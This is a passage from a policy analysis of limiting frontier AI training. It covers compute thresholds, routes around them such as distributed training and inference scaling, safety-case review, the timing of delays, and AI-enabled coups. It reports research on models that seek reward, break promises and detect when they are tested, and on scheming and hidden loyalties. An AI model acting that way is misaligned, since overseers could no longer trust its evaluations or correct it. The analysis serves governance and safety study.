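The formula also shows how fast a training ceiling would have to fall. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require no approval below 10^22, a hundredfold difference. If research continued and the thresholds stayed fixed, then after about 50 months at the slow end of Barnett's range, or 13 months at the fast end, developers could build a model without approval that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends including a way to update any such threshold. The treaty includes one, but each reduction would subject smaller clusters, and therefore more owners, to inspection.

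The formula assumes that the rival learns every new method, that each method saves the same proportion of compute for small developers as for large ones, and that the rival lacks only compute, not data or skilled staff. It also assumes that the leader stops advancing, which is unrealistic unless a treaty requires it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both sides use the same methods and only the leader adds chips, the rival never catches up. The rival still reaches the leader's starting level of ability when the formula predicts, and if that level is dangerous, the leader's later progress doesn't make it safer.

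### How researchers estimate the rate

Ho and colleagues compared how well 231 language models predicted standard collections of text. They started with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of weights and the amount of data it learned from. They then added the publication date, so that a newer model could perform as if it had more weights and data than it did. They calculated the halving time from how fast this apparent increase grew. Their central estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

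That study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and its data end in 2023. Its lead author, Anson Ho, now thinks progress is faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

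The top of Barnett's range comes from Aaron Scher, the treaty proposal's lead author. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the least compute used to reach each of several performance levels on a ten-benchmark index fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold per year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Scher's own overall guess is 20-fold. One commenter objected that the wide spread showed the method was unreliable and that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, but still thought threefold was too low and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year on Scher's measure.

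Two other estimates are lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also with Ho as lead author, gives about sixfold a year by its main method. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay fixed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Catch-up from a tenth | Catch-up from a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with fixed data and model size | 59 months | 118 months |
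| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60-fold | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | 7 months | 13 months |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher counts everything that helps a follower save compute, including distillation from the leader's models, while Gundlach leaves out better data. The faster rates are more relevant to a selective limit, such as a chip ban on one country, because the leaders keep releasing better models for others to copy. If a ceiling applied to everyone, followers could distil today's best models into ones that need less compute, but they would have no stronger model to learn from.

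### Savings that appear only at large scale

The formula may also overestimate what small developers can achieve. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements, which together raised efficiency less than tenfold. They estimate that innovations they didn't test raised it by less than another factor of ten.

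Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. In experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A method like this saves a large developer far more compute than a small one.

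If most progress is of this kind, small rivals catch up much more slowly than the table suggests. A training ceiling would also last longer, because nobody could lawfully train at the scale where the largest savings appear. However, the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that the study extrapolates its results across five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the progress, in which case small developers might benefit more.

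### How far ordinary hardware lags behind

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

More recent comparisons cover open-weight models of any size, many of them too large for a gaming GPU. Epoch AI estimates that these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, open models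 such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

These lags are much shorter than most of the catch-up times in the table because the owner of a gaming GPU doesn't have to train the model. A company with thousands of chips does that and publishes the weights, so a ceiling on training could cut off the supply of better models.

### Ways around a limit on training

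A developer without a large data centre may be able to spread a training run over many small sites. One of the 16-chip clusters that the treaty leaves uninspected would take about two years to reach the training ceiling. A hundred of them, working together with no loss of speed, would take about a week. The chips for all hundred would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and any government could afford.

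Training across several sites would be somewhat slower, because the sites have to exchange model updates over internet links that carry far less data than the cables inside a data centre. But frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing methods that need less communication. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet.

Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could cap the memory of uninspected clusters so that a large model would not fit, or reduce the number of chips an owner may keep without inspection. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, and intelligence agencies could search for the people behind it. Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic, and that lowering the limit on cluster size would make enforcement more intrusive.

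Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds, as today's "reasoning" models do. In a simple mathematical model that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* borrows from other researchers, halving the training compute and doubling the inference compute leaves performance unchanged. A developer limited to a tenth of the training compute could then compensate by using ten times as much compute for each answer. That would be expensive for a service with millions of users, but affordable for a few important tasks. A ceiling on training compute alone would not cover this extra inference. If dangerous results required enormous amounts of inference, though, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

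A limit would fail most abruptly if someone trained a dangerous model despite it, because inspectors would then have to look for clusters of a few chips instead of large data centres. Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" even if it cannot cause a catastrophe itself, as long as it could substantially help to build another that can. On this definition, the failure might come well before any AI could attempt a takeover.

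### AI that does AI research

If AI systems doubled the pace of progress, every catch-up time in the table would halve. A more extreme possibility is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating AI research without additional chips or human researchers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the conditions for this. AI must take over a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit overall progress. It must also do more research per unit of compute, or each task will get less research done as the same chips are divided among more tasks. Both improvements have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

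Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research effort, and progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for the share of tasks. For efficiency it is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the research staff required has grown almost as fast. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the data are poor and mostly come from a time when humans did the research.

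The compute in this model is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers, and a treaty that capped only training would leave it largely unrestricted. But Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, and a ceiling would restrict both. Ho is inclined to doubt that an explosion will happen, partly because past gains in efficiency seem to have depended on ever larger training runs. If so, a training ceiling would itself substantially hinder runaway research. Ho still gives a roughly 15% chance that automated research would make AI 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that speed, a rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute would catch up in about five months.

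There are early signs of faster work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But this measures only programming, and a team can write code much faster without having better ideas about what to build.

### Whether the leader stays ahead

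Cheaper training lets more developers reproduce existing abilities, but it also lets the leading developers build more capable systems. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. In their example of the access effect, training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer that kept spending the larger sum could build a much better system.

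Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous abilities first and keep an advantage as those abilities spread. They expect this advantage to grow in practice, because leading companies raise their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret. Governments can therefore address the most severe risks for a time by overseeing a few large developers, which could also use their lead to build defences. Where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, as they may in biology, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare early to restrict the spread of the ability itself.

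*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* reaches a different conclusion about the lead. It uses a scaling law in which a model's prediction error depends on its effective training compute, *C*:

error = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the error by about 30%, so each increase removes less error than the one before.

The paper compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both benefit equally from better chips and methods. With the paper's figures, the difference in their errors peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to about 0.09 by the tenth year, when the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much. The timing of the peak is uncertain because an older scaling law puts it at about ten years.

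The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Pilz and colleagues accept that the leader's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful, and *Meek Models* accepts that a tiny difference in error might decide a contest between adversaries. The real-world data on training in *Meek Models* are inconclusive. The open-weight gap has widened slightly since October 2025, which supports Pilz and colleagues' view, but half a year is too short to settle the question.

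Which account is right matters a great deal to a plan for a leader's aligned AI to protect everyone else, but much less to a limit meant to keep anyone from having a particular dangerous ability, because on either account that ability eventually becomes cheap to obtain. *Meek Models* describes the period when the leader has a large advantage as a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few developers.

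### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the option of restraining AI, and judges how easily they could undo each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and inference scaling; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive and spread on its own |
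| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; lack of deterrence |

The permanent losses all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Most of the reversible ones are political, but they may still be hard to reverse. A government could change its mind about inspections tomorrow, yet may not do so for decades. The ratings are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements. Even a permanent change need not make limits unworkable right away. Governments can respond to better algorithms by lowering thresholds for some time, though with a growing burden, until a dangerous model needs so little compute that a single consumer GPU could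 train it.

Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is. This is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it doesn't establish how early they should act, and the same argument would have applied at any time in the past decade. Carlsmith also supports "building the brakes" before anyone knows whether they will be needed, but warns that badly designed restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

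The time needed to prepare is a stronger reason to start now. Fully secure chip monitoring is estimated to take two to five years to develop. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it will be 9 to 240 times lower by the time the monitoring is ready. At Ho's tenfold rate, it will be 100 to 100,000 times lower. A government that waits until it sees a dangerous model before starting work might end up with a system designed for clusters far larger than the ones it needs to find.

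Barnett recommends measures that impose a fairly small burden: track chips, keep their production concentrated, develop monitoring, require information from AI companies, and build trust with China. These would make a later halt easier to enforce, but none of them slows algorithmic progress or stops a company from training a dangerous model in the meantime. Preventing the losses Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse would require limits on research or training, which are much harder to justify to people not yet convinced of the danger.

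## Lifting a limit, and what alignment work must supply

Unless a limit is permanent, someone eventually has to decide that a system is safe enough to build. The evidence for that decision has to come from alignment research and related work on testing and containing models. If the limit stops working or a new government abandons it first, developers will build the next model whether or not anyone knows how to make it safe.

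### How approval would work

Carlsmith would have governments approve AI within their own countries much as they approve aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes but doesn't build them, and manufacturers still compete. AI companies likewise would not have to merge or share their methods. Before taking a potentially dangerous step, a company would give the regulator a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting.

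Carlsmith's outline and the advice that Barrett and colleagues give to reviewers combine into roughly this procedure:

1. The developer describes the system, including its tools and safeguards, and states who will use it and what harm the safety case rules out.
2. The developer submits the safety case and its evidence, and explains how long the case should remain valid.
3. Independent reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, and look for flaws in every step of the argument.
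4. The regulator approves the step, refuses it or asks for more evidence.
5. Before moving to the next level of capability, the developer makes a new case.

Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers solve alignment permanently. A method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next, so the rules would still apply at each level. The standard might also change over time, for example if unapproved projects were catching up, because holding back a careful developer would then do less good.

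### Approval between rival states

A company can show an American regulator its secrets with some confidence that officials won't pass them to a competitor. Carlsmith doubts that the United States and China could set up a body that both would trust with their secrets. If the United States wanted to train a more capable model under a joint agreement, reviewers would need to know a great deal about its methods, and some of them might be Chinese or secretly work for China. The US government would have to assume that the methods would leak. If China had a secret project, the leak would speed it up, so information shared to show that the American model was safe could help build a dangerous one elsewhere. Inspectors under Scher and colleagues' treaty would already see the code for mid-sized training runs, but lifting the treaty's ceiling on larger runs would expose the methods behind the most valuable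 models in the world.

Carlsmith considers several ways to avoid this problem. The two countries could share their methods freely, but the leader would lose much of its lead. They could agree to stop without setting a procedure for starting again, which would avoid the leak but leave no orderly approval process. In principle, an AI reviewer could also examine a model inside a sealed computer and report only its verdict. Both governments would then have to trust the reviewer, and making it trustworthy is itself an alignment problem.

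### A safety case under review

Barrett and colleagues tested outside review on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It did not argue that the model was aligned. Google DeepMind reasoned that a schemer would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, and its tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

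Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They praised its clarity but found important gaps:

- It did not define "severe harm".
- It covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.
- It did not state how long it would remain valid, although developers are actively trying to give models some of the abilities that would undermine it.

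The reviewers also disputed the claim about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The crash involved trusted access to many machines but no stealth. This is a good objection to the claim about severe harm, but a weaker one to a claim about takeover. An AI seeking lasting control would have to keep people from responding once they noticed the damage, which would probably take much more than one faulty update.

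Barrett and colleagues attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular. However, even a flawless case of this kind would eventually stop applying. Once a model is stealthy and aware enough to cause severe harm, its developer has to show that the model would not cause that harm or that other safeguards would prevent it. A regulator can approve weak systems because they are incapable of such harm, but it increasingly needs evidence of alignment to approve stronger ones.

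### Outside reviews in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risks from Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it thought the model's ability to detect when it was being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's evidence did not adequately establish this. Reviewers of an earlier Anthropic risk report had also endorsed its risk estimate while doubting some of its arguments.

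METR based both verdicts partly on what happened after the model's release. METR would have been less confident in March if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding before release would not have that evidence, and nobody could safely gather it for a model capable of a takeover.

Outside reviewers also depend on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but each could withdraw silently or redact its own confidential information. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) describes external reviews in general as "far from independent".

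A licensing law could help by giving reviewers the right to see the evidence and public money to examine it. The current American process is a poor template because, as the Federation of American Scientists objects, it lets one official both set and apply the standard.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Even an independent reviewer with full access needs a test that can tell an aligned model from one that only looks aligned. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second "reward-seeking". As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave the same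 way.

The Apollo Research and OpenAI researchers told the two apart by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks that made them choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

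| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. These versions had not received the safety training that companies normally give models before release, and the trend appeared on only some of the tasks. The researchers also can't rule out that the documents influenced the models in some unintended way. But they first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, such as users or company leaders, and it correctly identified that party.

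A reward-seeking model tends to behave well whenever it is being graded, including on an approval test. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or reward-seeking, and that an aligned model would pass a test 99% of the time and a reward-seeking one 97%. A pass would raise the probability that the model is aligned from 50% to only 50.5%. If a reward-seeking model would pass just 20% of the time, a pass would raise it to 83%. Regulators therefore need tests that reward-seeking models are much more likely to fail than aligned ones. Adding more tests that both usually pass won't help much.

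The method of Højmark and colleagues is one candidate, but it requires permission to retrain copies of the model, which is far more access than a customer gets. Regulators would also benefit from seeing versions saved during training, since the change in o3 was visible only by comparing them. They should be wary of a developer that fixes a failed test by training the model until it passes, because the model may have learned only what the regulator looks for.

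Alignment research can currently give a regulator good reasons to refuse a model, but it is much worse at providing reasons to approve one, because a model that shows no reward-seeking in coding tasks may still behave differently in situations nobody has tested. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how researchers deliberately create misaligned models so they can check whether a test or remedy works on a model whose flaws they already know. This is useful preparation, but a superintelligence might not fail in the same ways.

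### How long a delay is worth

Waiting for better evidence is risky, because people continue to die and civilisation remains exposed to other disasters. Carlsmith asks whether another year of delay reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than the background risk that people run during that year. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually, so an individual's background risk is 0.75%. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, or about 10% over a century.

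In a simplified example, the risk from misaligned AI starts at 20% and falls by a fifth with each year of delay, and safe superintelligence would eliminate the background risks. The first year of delay removes 4 percentage points of AI risk, the eighth removes 0.84 and the ninth 0.67. On the 0.75% figure for annual background risk, it is therefore worth waiting eight years, by which time the AI risk is about 3.4%. On the 0.1% figure, it is worth waiting 17 years, until the AI risk is below 0.5%.

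In this model, the level of risk at which to stop waiting is roughly the background risk divided by the rate of progress, which is 0.75% divided by a fifth, or 3.75%. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach that level, but not the level itself. This is why Carlsmith objects to advocates who would keep a limit until someone produces a formal proof of safety, or who support a pause however low the risk and however slow the progress. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* also finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

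### Bostrom's case for shorter delays

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom compares them to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom an operation is risky but doing nothing is eventually fatal. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance *x* of it killing everyone satisfied

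(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%.

In the model from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, some delay is best when developers can wait for the technology to become safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the wait is 9.4 years. When safety improves very slowly, launching sooner is better in most cases, because people die during the wait and the technology becomes only slightly safer.

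Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of the scenarios, the best strategy is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Better tests can make that pause more useful without making the system itself safer. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years but slightly raises the risk.

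Bostrom's delays are shorter than Carlsmith's partly because Bostrom assumes people have an average of 40 years left to live, which implies a 2.5% annual risk of death. Carlsmith thinks this is too high. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so 2.5% may be more accurate for a long delay, but it overstates how many people would die during a short one.

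The next table shows how many years it is worth waiting under each of the three background risks, using Carlsmith's comparison and again a starting risk of 20%.

| Yearly fall in the AI risk | 2.5% (Bostrom) | 0.75% (individual deaths) | 0.1% (other existential catastrophes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | Under 1 | 10 | 29 |
| A fifth | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| Two-fifths | 3 | 5 | 9 |

A larger disagreement is about whose interests count. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Carlsmith calls leaving them out "a morally glaring omission". Bostrom acknowledges that the paper covers only one perspective, and cites his earlier work showing that very long delays can in theory be best for humanity's long-term future. The last column of the table is most relevant for anyone who gives future generations substantial weight.

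Carlsmith also doubts that the model captures what people now alive want. If it did, they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and most people clearly aren't. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". This is a fair reading of Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly, but it gives too little weight to the pause he recommends before deployment.

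These calculations assume that a limit works perfectly and that the AI risk falls at a steady, known rate. Nobody can measure the starting risk or the rate. The background risk could also rise during a delay, for example if weaker AI made biological weapons easier to build. Better algorithms erode the limit, so it may not last for 17 or 29 years. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding dangerous AI back for at least a few years, but is much more doubtful about decades.

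### Dividing effort between regulation and alignment

In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, Barten puts regulation first and suggests leaving industry to prove that its aligned systems are safe. This fits the approval procedure, in which the developer writes the safety case. But the regulator must be able to recognise a bad proof, and outside reviewers have found serious weaknesses in developers' arguments. Even a strategy that puts regulation first therefore needs some alignment researchers who don't work for the developers.

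Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt development and doubt that current alignment research can succeed. *The Problem*, a statement by their organisation, MIRI, describes the field as "nowhere near" being able to give a superintelligence worthwhile goals. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively soon. They argue that engineers normally make AI work by failing and correcting their mistakes repeatedly, but a failure with superintelligence could leave nobody to correct it. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose using the time gained from a ban to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable researchers could solve the problem.

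The difficulty of alignment is less settled than this suggests. Lawfare lists it among three open questions that the book does not conclusively answer. A reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, so the lack of success so far is weak evidence that it can't be solved. *PSA*, a post by two people in AI safety, also points out that little work aims directly at aligning superintelligence. If this is right and the problem can be solved, a few more researchers could make an unusually large difference.

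Carlsmith supports both restraint and technical work. Having people with enhanced intelligence do the research would probably take more than a decade, because scientists would first have to develop the enhancement method and create the enhanced people. A ban might not last that long. The enhanced researchers would also probably have to study real AI systems eventually, which would raise the question again of which systems are safe enough to build.

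Carlsmith would rather have AI systems do much of the alignment research, since they could work far faster than people. The limit would then need an exception for the models and computing power involved, and regulators would have to judge whether those models were trustworthy. The o3 results are a reason for caution, because a reward-seeking model might produce safety research that only looks right to whoever checks it.

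Much of the disagreement is about how long a limit can last. Governments that could keep one in place for several decades might have time to try human enhancement. If a limit can last only five years, most of its benefit depends on whether alignment researchers are ready to use that time.

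## The dangers of limiting access, and the case for openness

Limiting access to advanced AI has its own dangers, which depend on whom the limits cover. If they cover only some actors, the few companies or governments that still have access might misuse the AI or lose control of it. Limits on everyone avoid that problem, but enforcing them takes surveillance and force, which could themselves become a threat.

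### Coups with AI instead of soldiers

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this safeguard by doing their work. They describe three conditions that would make such a coup easier:

- A leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader, for example in the armed forces.
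- Someone inside an AI company secretly trains its models to serve them. If those models help to build later ones, the hidden loyalty could spread.
- A small group has sole use of AI far more capable than anyone else's, which gives it an advantage in hacking, weapons design and strategy.

A selective limit can create the third condition by design. In the earlier example, cutting the number of actors from twenty to two lowered the risk of an AI takeover from 64% to 10%. Suppose that each of the two might also seize power for itself, because nobody else could match its AI, and that a human dictatorship would be as bad as an AI takeover. The limit would still reduce the total risk unless each had more than about a 37% chance of seizing power. Better defence would weaken the case for the limit. If defensive AI could defeat four out of five takeover attempts, that threshold would fall to about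 9%, or lower if having so few owners weakened the defence.

A coup could also make an AI takeover easier, because conspirators would have to give their AI control of weapons and networks while letting very few people check what it did.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to test models for hidden loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and share the most powerful capabilities among several bodies that can check one another. They don't conclude that everyone should have the strongest models. Much of what they propose is alignment work, but it aims for models that will sometimes disobey their owners.

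Governments are among those who might misuse exclusive access. After the June order against Anthropic, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned American developers that, until Congress acts, officials can suspend their flagship products with little notice. A government that can cut everyone else off from the strongest models may also be able to keep them for itself.

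### A regulator that owns no AI

Carlsmith worries much less about a regulator that can only tell companies to stop or go than about a body that also controls the AI. A corrupt aviation official can ground an airline's planes but doesn't acquire them. The more dangerous arrangements are a single project that does all frontier development and a country that gains overwhelming military power, perhaps through AI, and uses that power to enforce the limit on everyone else.

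Rival states would find it hard to separate regulation from ownership, because they have no neutral body they both trust to judge their models. If they solved this by pooling their methods, they might end up with one shared project. Carlsmith counts this tendency towards centralisation among the main ways restraint could do more harm than good.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues that a board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology could become the most powerful group in the world. Carlsmith answers this kind of worry by pointing out that governments regulate new technologies all the time. But an aircraft licence doesn't give an airline power over everyone without one, as a licence to build advanced AI might. A board that approved only one company, or only the president's allies,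 would create exclusive access even if it owned no chips.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and giving the rules an expiry date. Barten wants limits to last as long as the danger, so an expiry date could end them too early unless legislators renewed them. Leaving AI unregulated could also concentrate power, since ordinary competition might leave one company or state dominant. Slower development would give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances, but Carlsmith warns that the distribution of power could easily get worse during a pause.

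### Surveillance, and a state nobody can remove

One LessWrong reader objected to Barten's proposal, arguing that permanently preventing unauthorised AGI would require a state far more stable than any in history. To last for centuries, the state would need enough surveillance and force to prevent rebellion, so nobody could remove it if it became oppressive. Democracies are designed to depend as little as possible on officials' goodwill, but the reader could not imagine a way to enforce the limit that officials couldn't also use to silence dissidents or enrich themselves. The result could be lock-in, a bad society that lasts indefinitely, even without an AI takeover.

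Bostrom accepts such powers under some conditions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If almost anyone could cheaply build a weapon that destroyed a city, some people would use it, and punishing them afterwards would be too late. Civilisation might then survive only with extremely effective preventive policing, and with global governance if some states refused to police their own people.

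Bostrom's most extreme example of surveillance is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck while software looked for suspicious activity. He doesn't claim to know that any possible technology would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it. He also warns that such a surveillance system could give a later tyrant a ready-made means of control.

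Whether AI calls for mass surveillance depends on how much hardware a dangerous system needs. If it needs thousands of chips, governments can monitor data centres and leave most people alone. If a gaming computer is enough, anyone might be building a dangerous system, and very little short of Nick Bostrom's "freedom tag", a device everyone would wear that constantly records what they do, could rule that out.

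Barten told the reader that people would keep their democracies and freedom of expression, and that some companies and researchers would merely be unable to do things they wanted to do, as under many other regulations. The reader replied that the main problem remained, because somebody would still need the power to physically stop every unauthorised project.

Barten is probably right about large data centres. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also hold that rules can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s uninspected. Its rules for larger clusters would burden some businesses and universities, but would hardly create a police state.

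However, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall as algorithms improved. To keep the same level of protection, governments would have to lower it to one chip after about two and a half years if the compute needed for a given model fell threefold a year, or after about 14 months if it fell tenfold a year. With a one-chip limit, inspectors would have to check gaming computers as well.

Howard argues that enforcement would have to extend to people's homes from the start, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model. Howard quotes the policy expert Yo Shavit, who calls policing personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". If a gaming computer did a tenth of an H100's work and lost no time to slow connections, about 2,900 of them could reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290,000 computers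 over the same period. The smaller project is conceivable, but its organisers would probably have to recruit thousands of strangers, so the police might well find them without searching anyone's computer.

A ban on research would slow the fall in the chip limit, but it would require more personal monitoring, with interviews, employment checks and intelligence agencies looking for secret groups. Carlsmith finds even effective compute monitoring somewhat frightening, and uses the words "extremely scary" for what it would take to be highly confident that nobody was doing illicit research.

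Governments could accept less certainty. They already outlaw some research on biological and chemical weapons, and Carlsmith expects that a serious domestic ban on AI research would also deter most people. International bans have a worse record. The Soviet Union ran a huge bioweapons programme for many years despite one, because nobody could effectively check compliance. Barten's comparison with ordinary regulation therefore works for a limit that lasts a few years and tolerates some evasion, but it is much less convincing for the limit Barten's argument needs, which must stop everyone indefinitely.

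### The case for openness

Howard first argues that nobody can build a general-purpose tool that can't be misused. To prevent misuse, a developer can only keep the full model to itself and offer the public a restricted service. Those with the full model would then have a great advantage over everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them.

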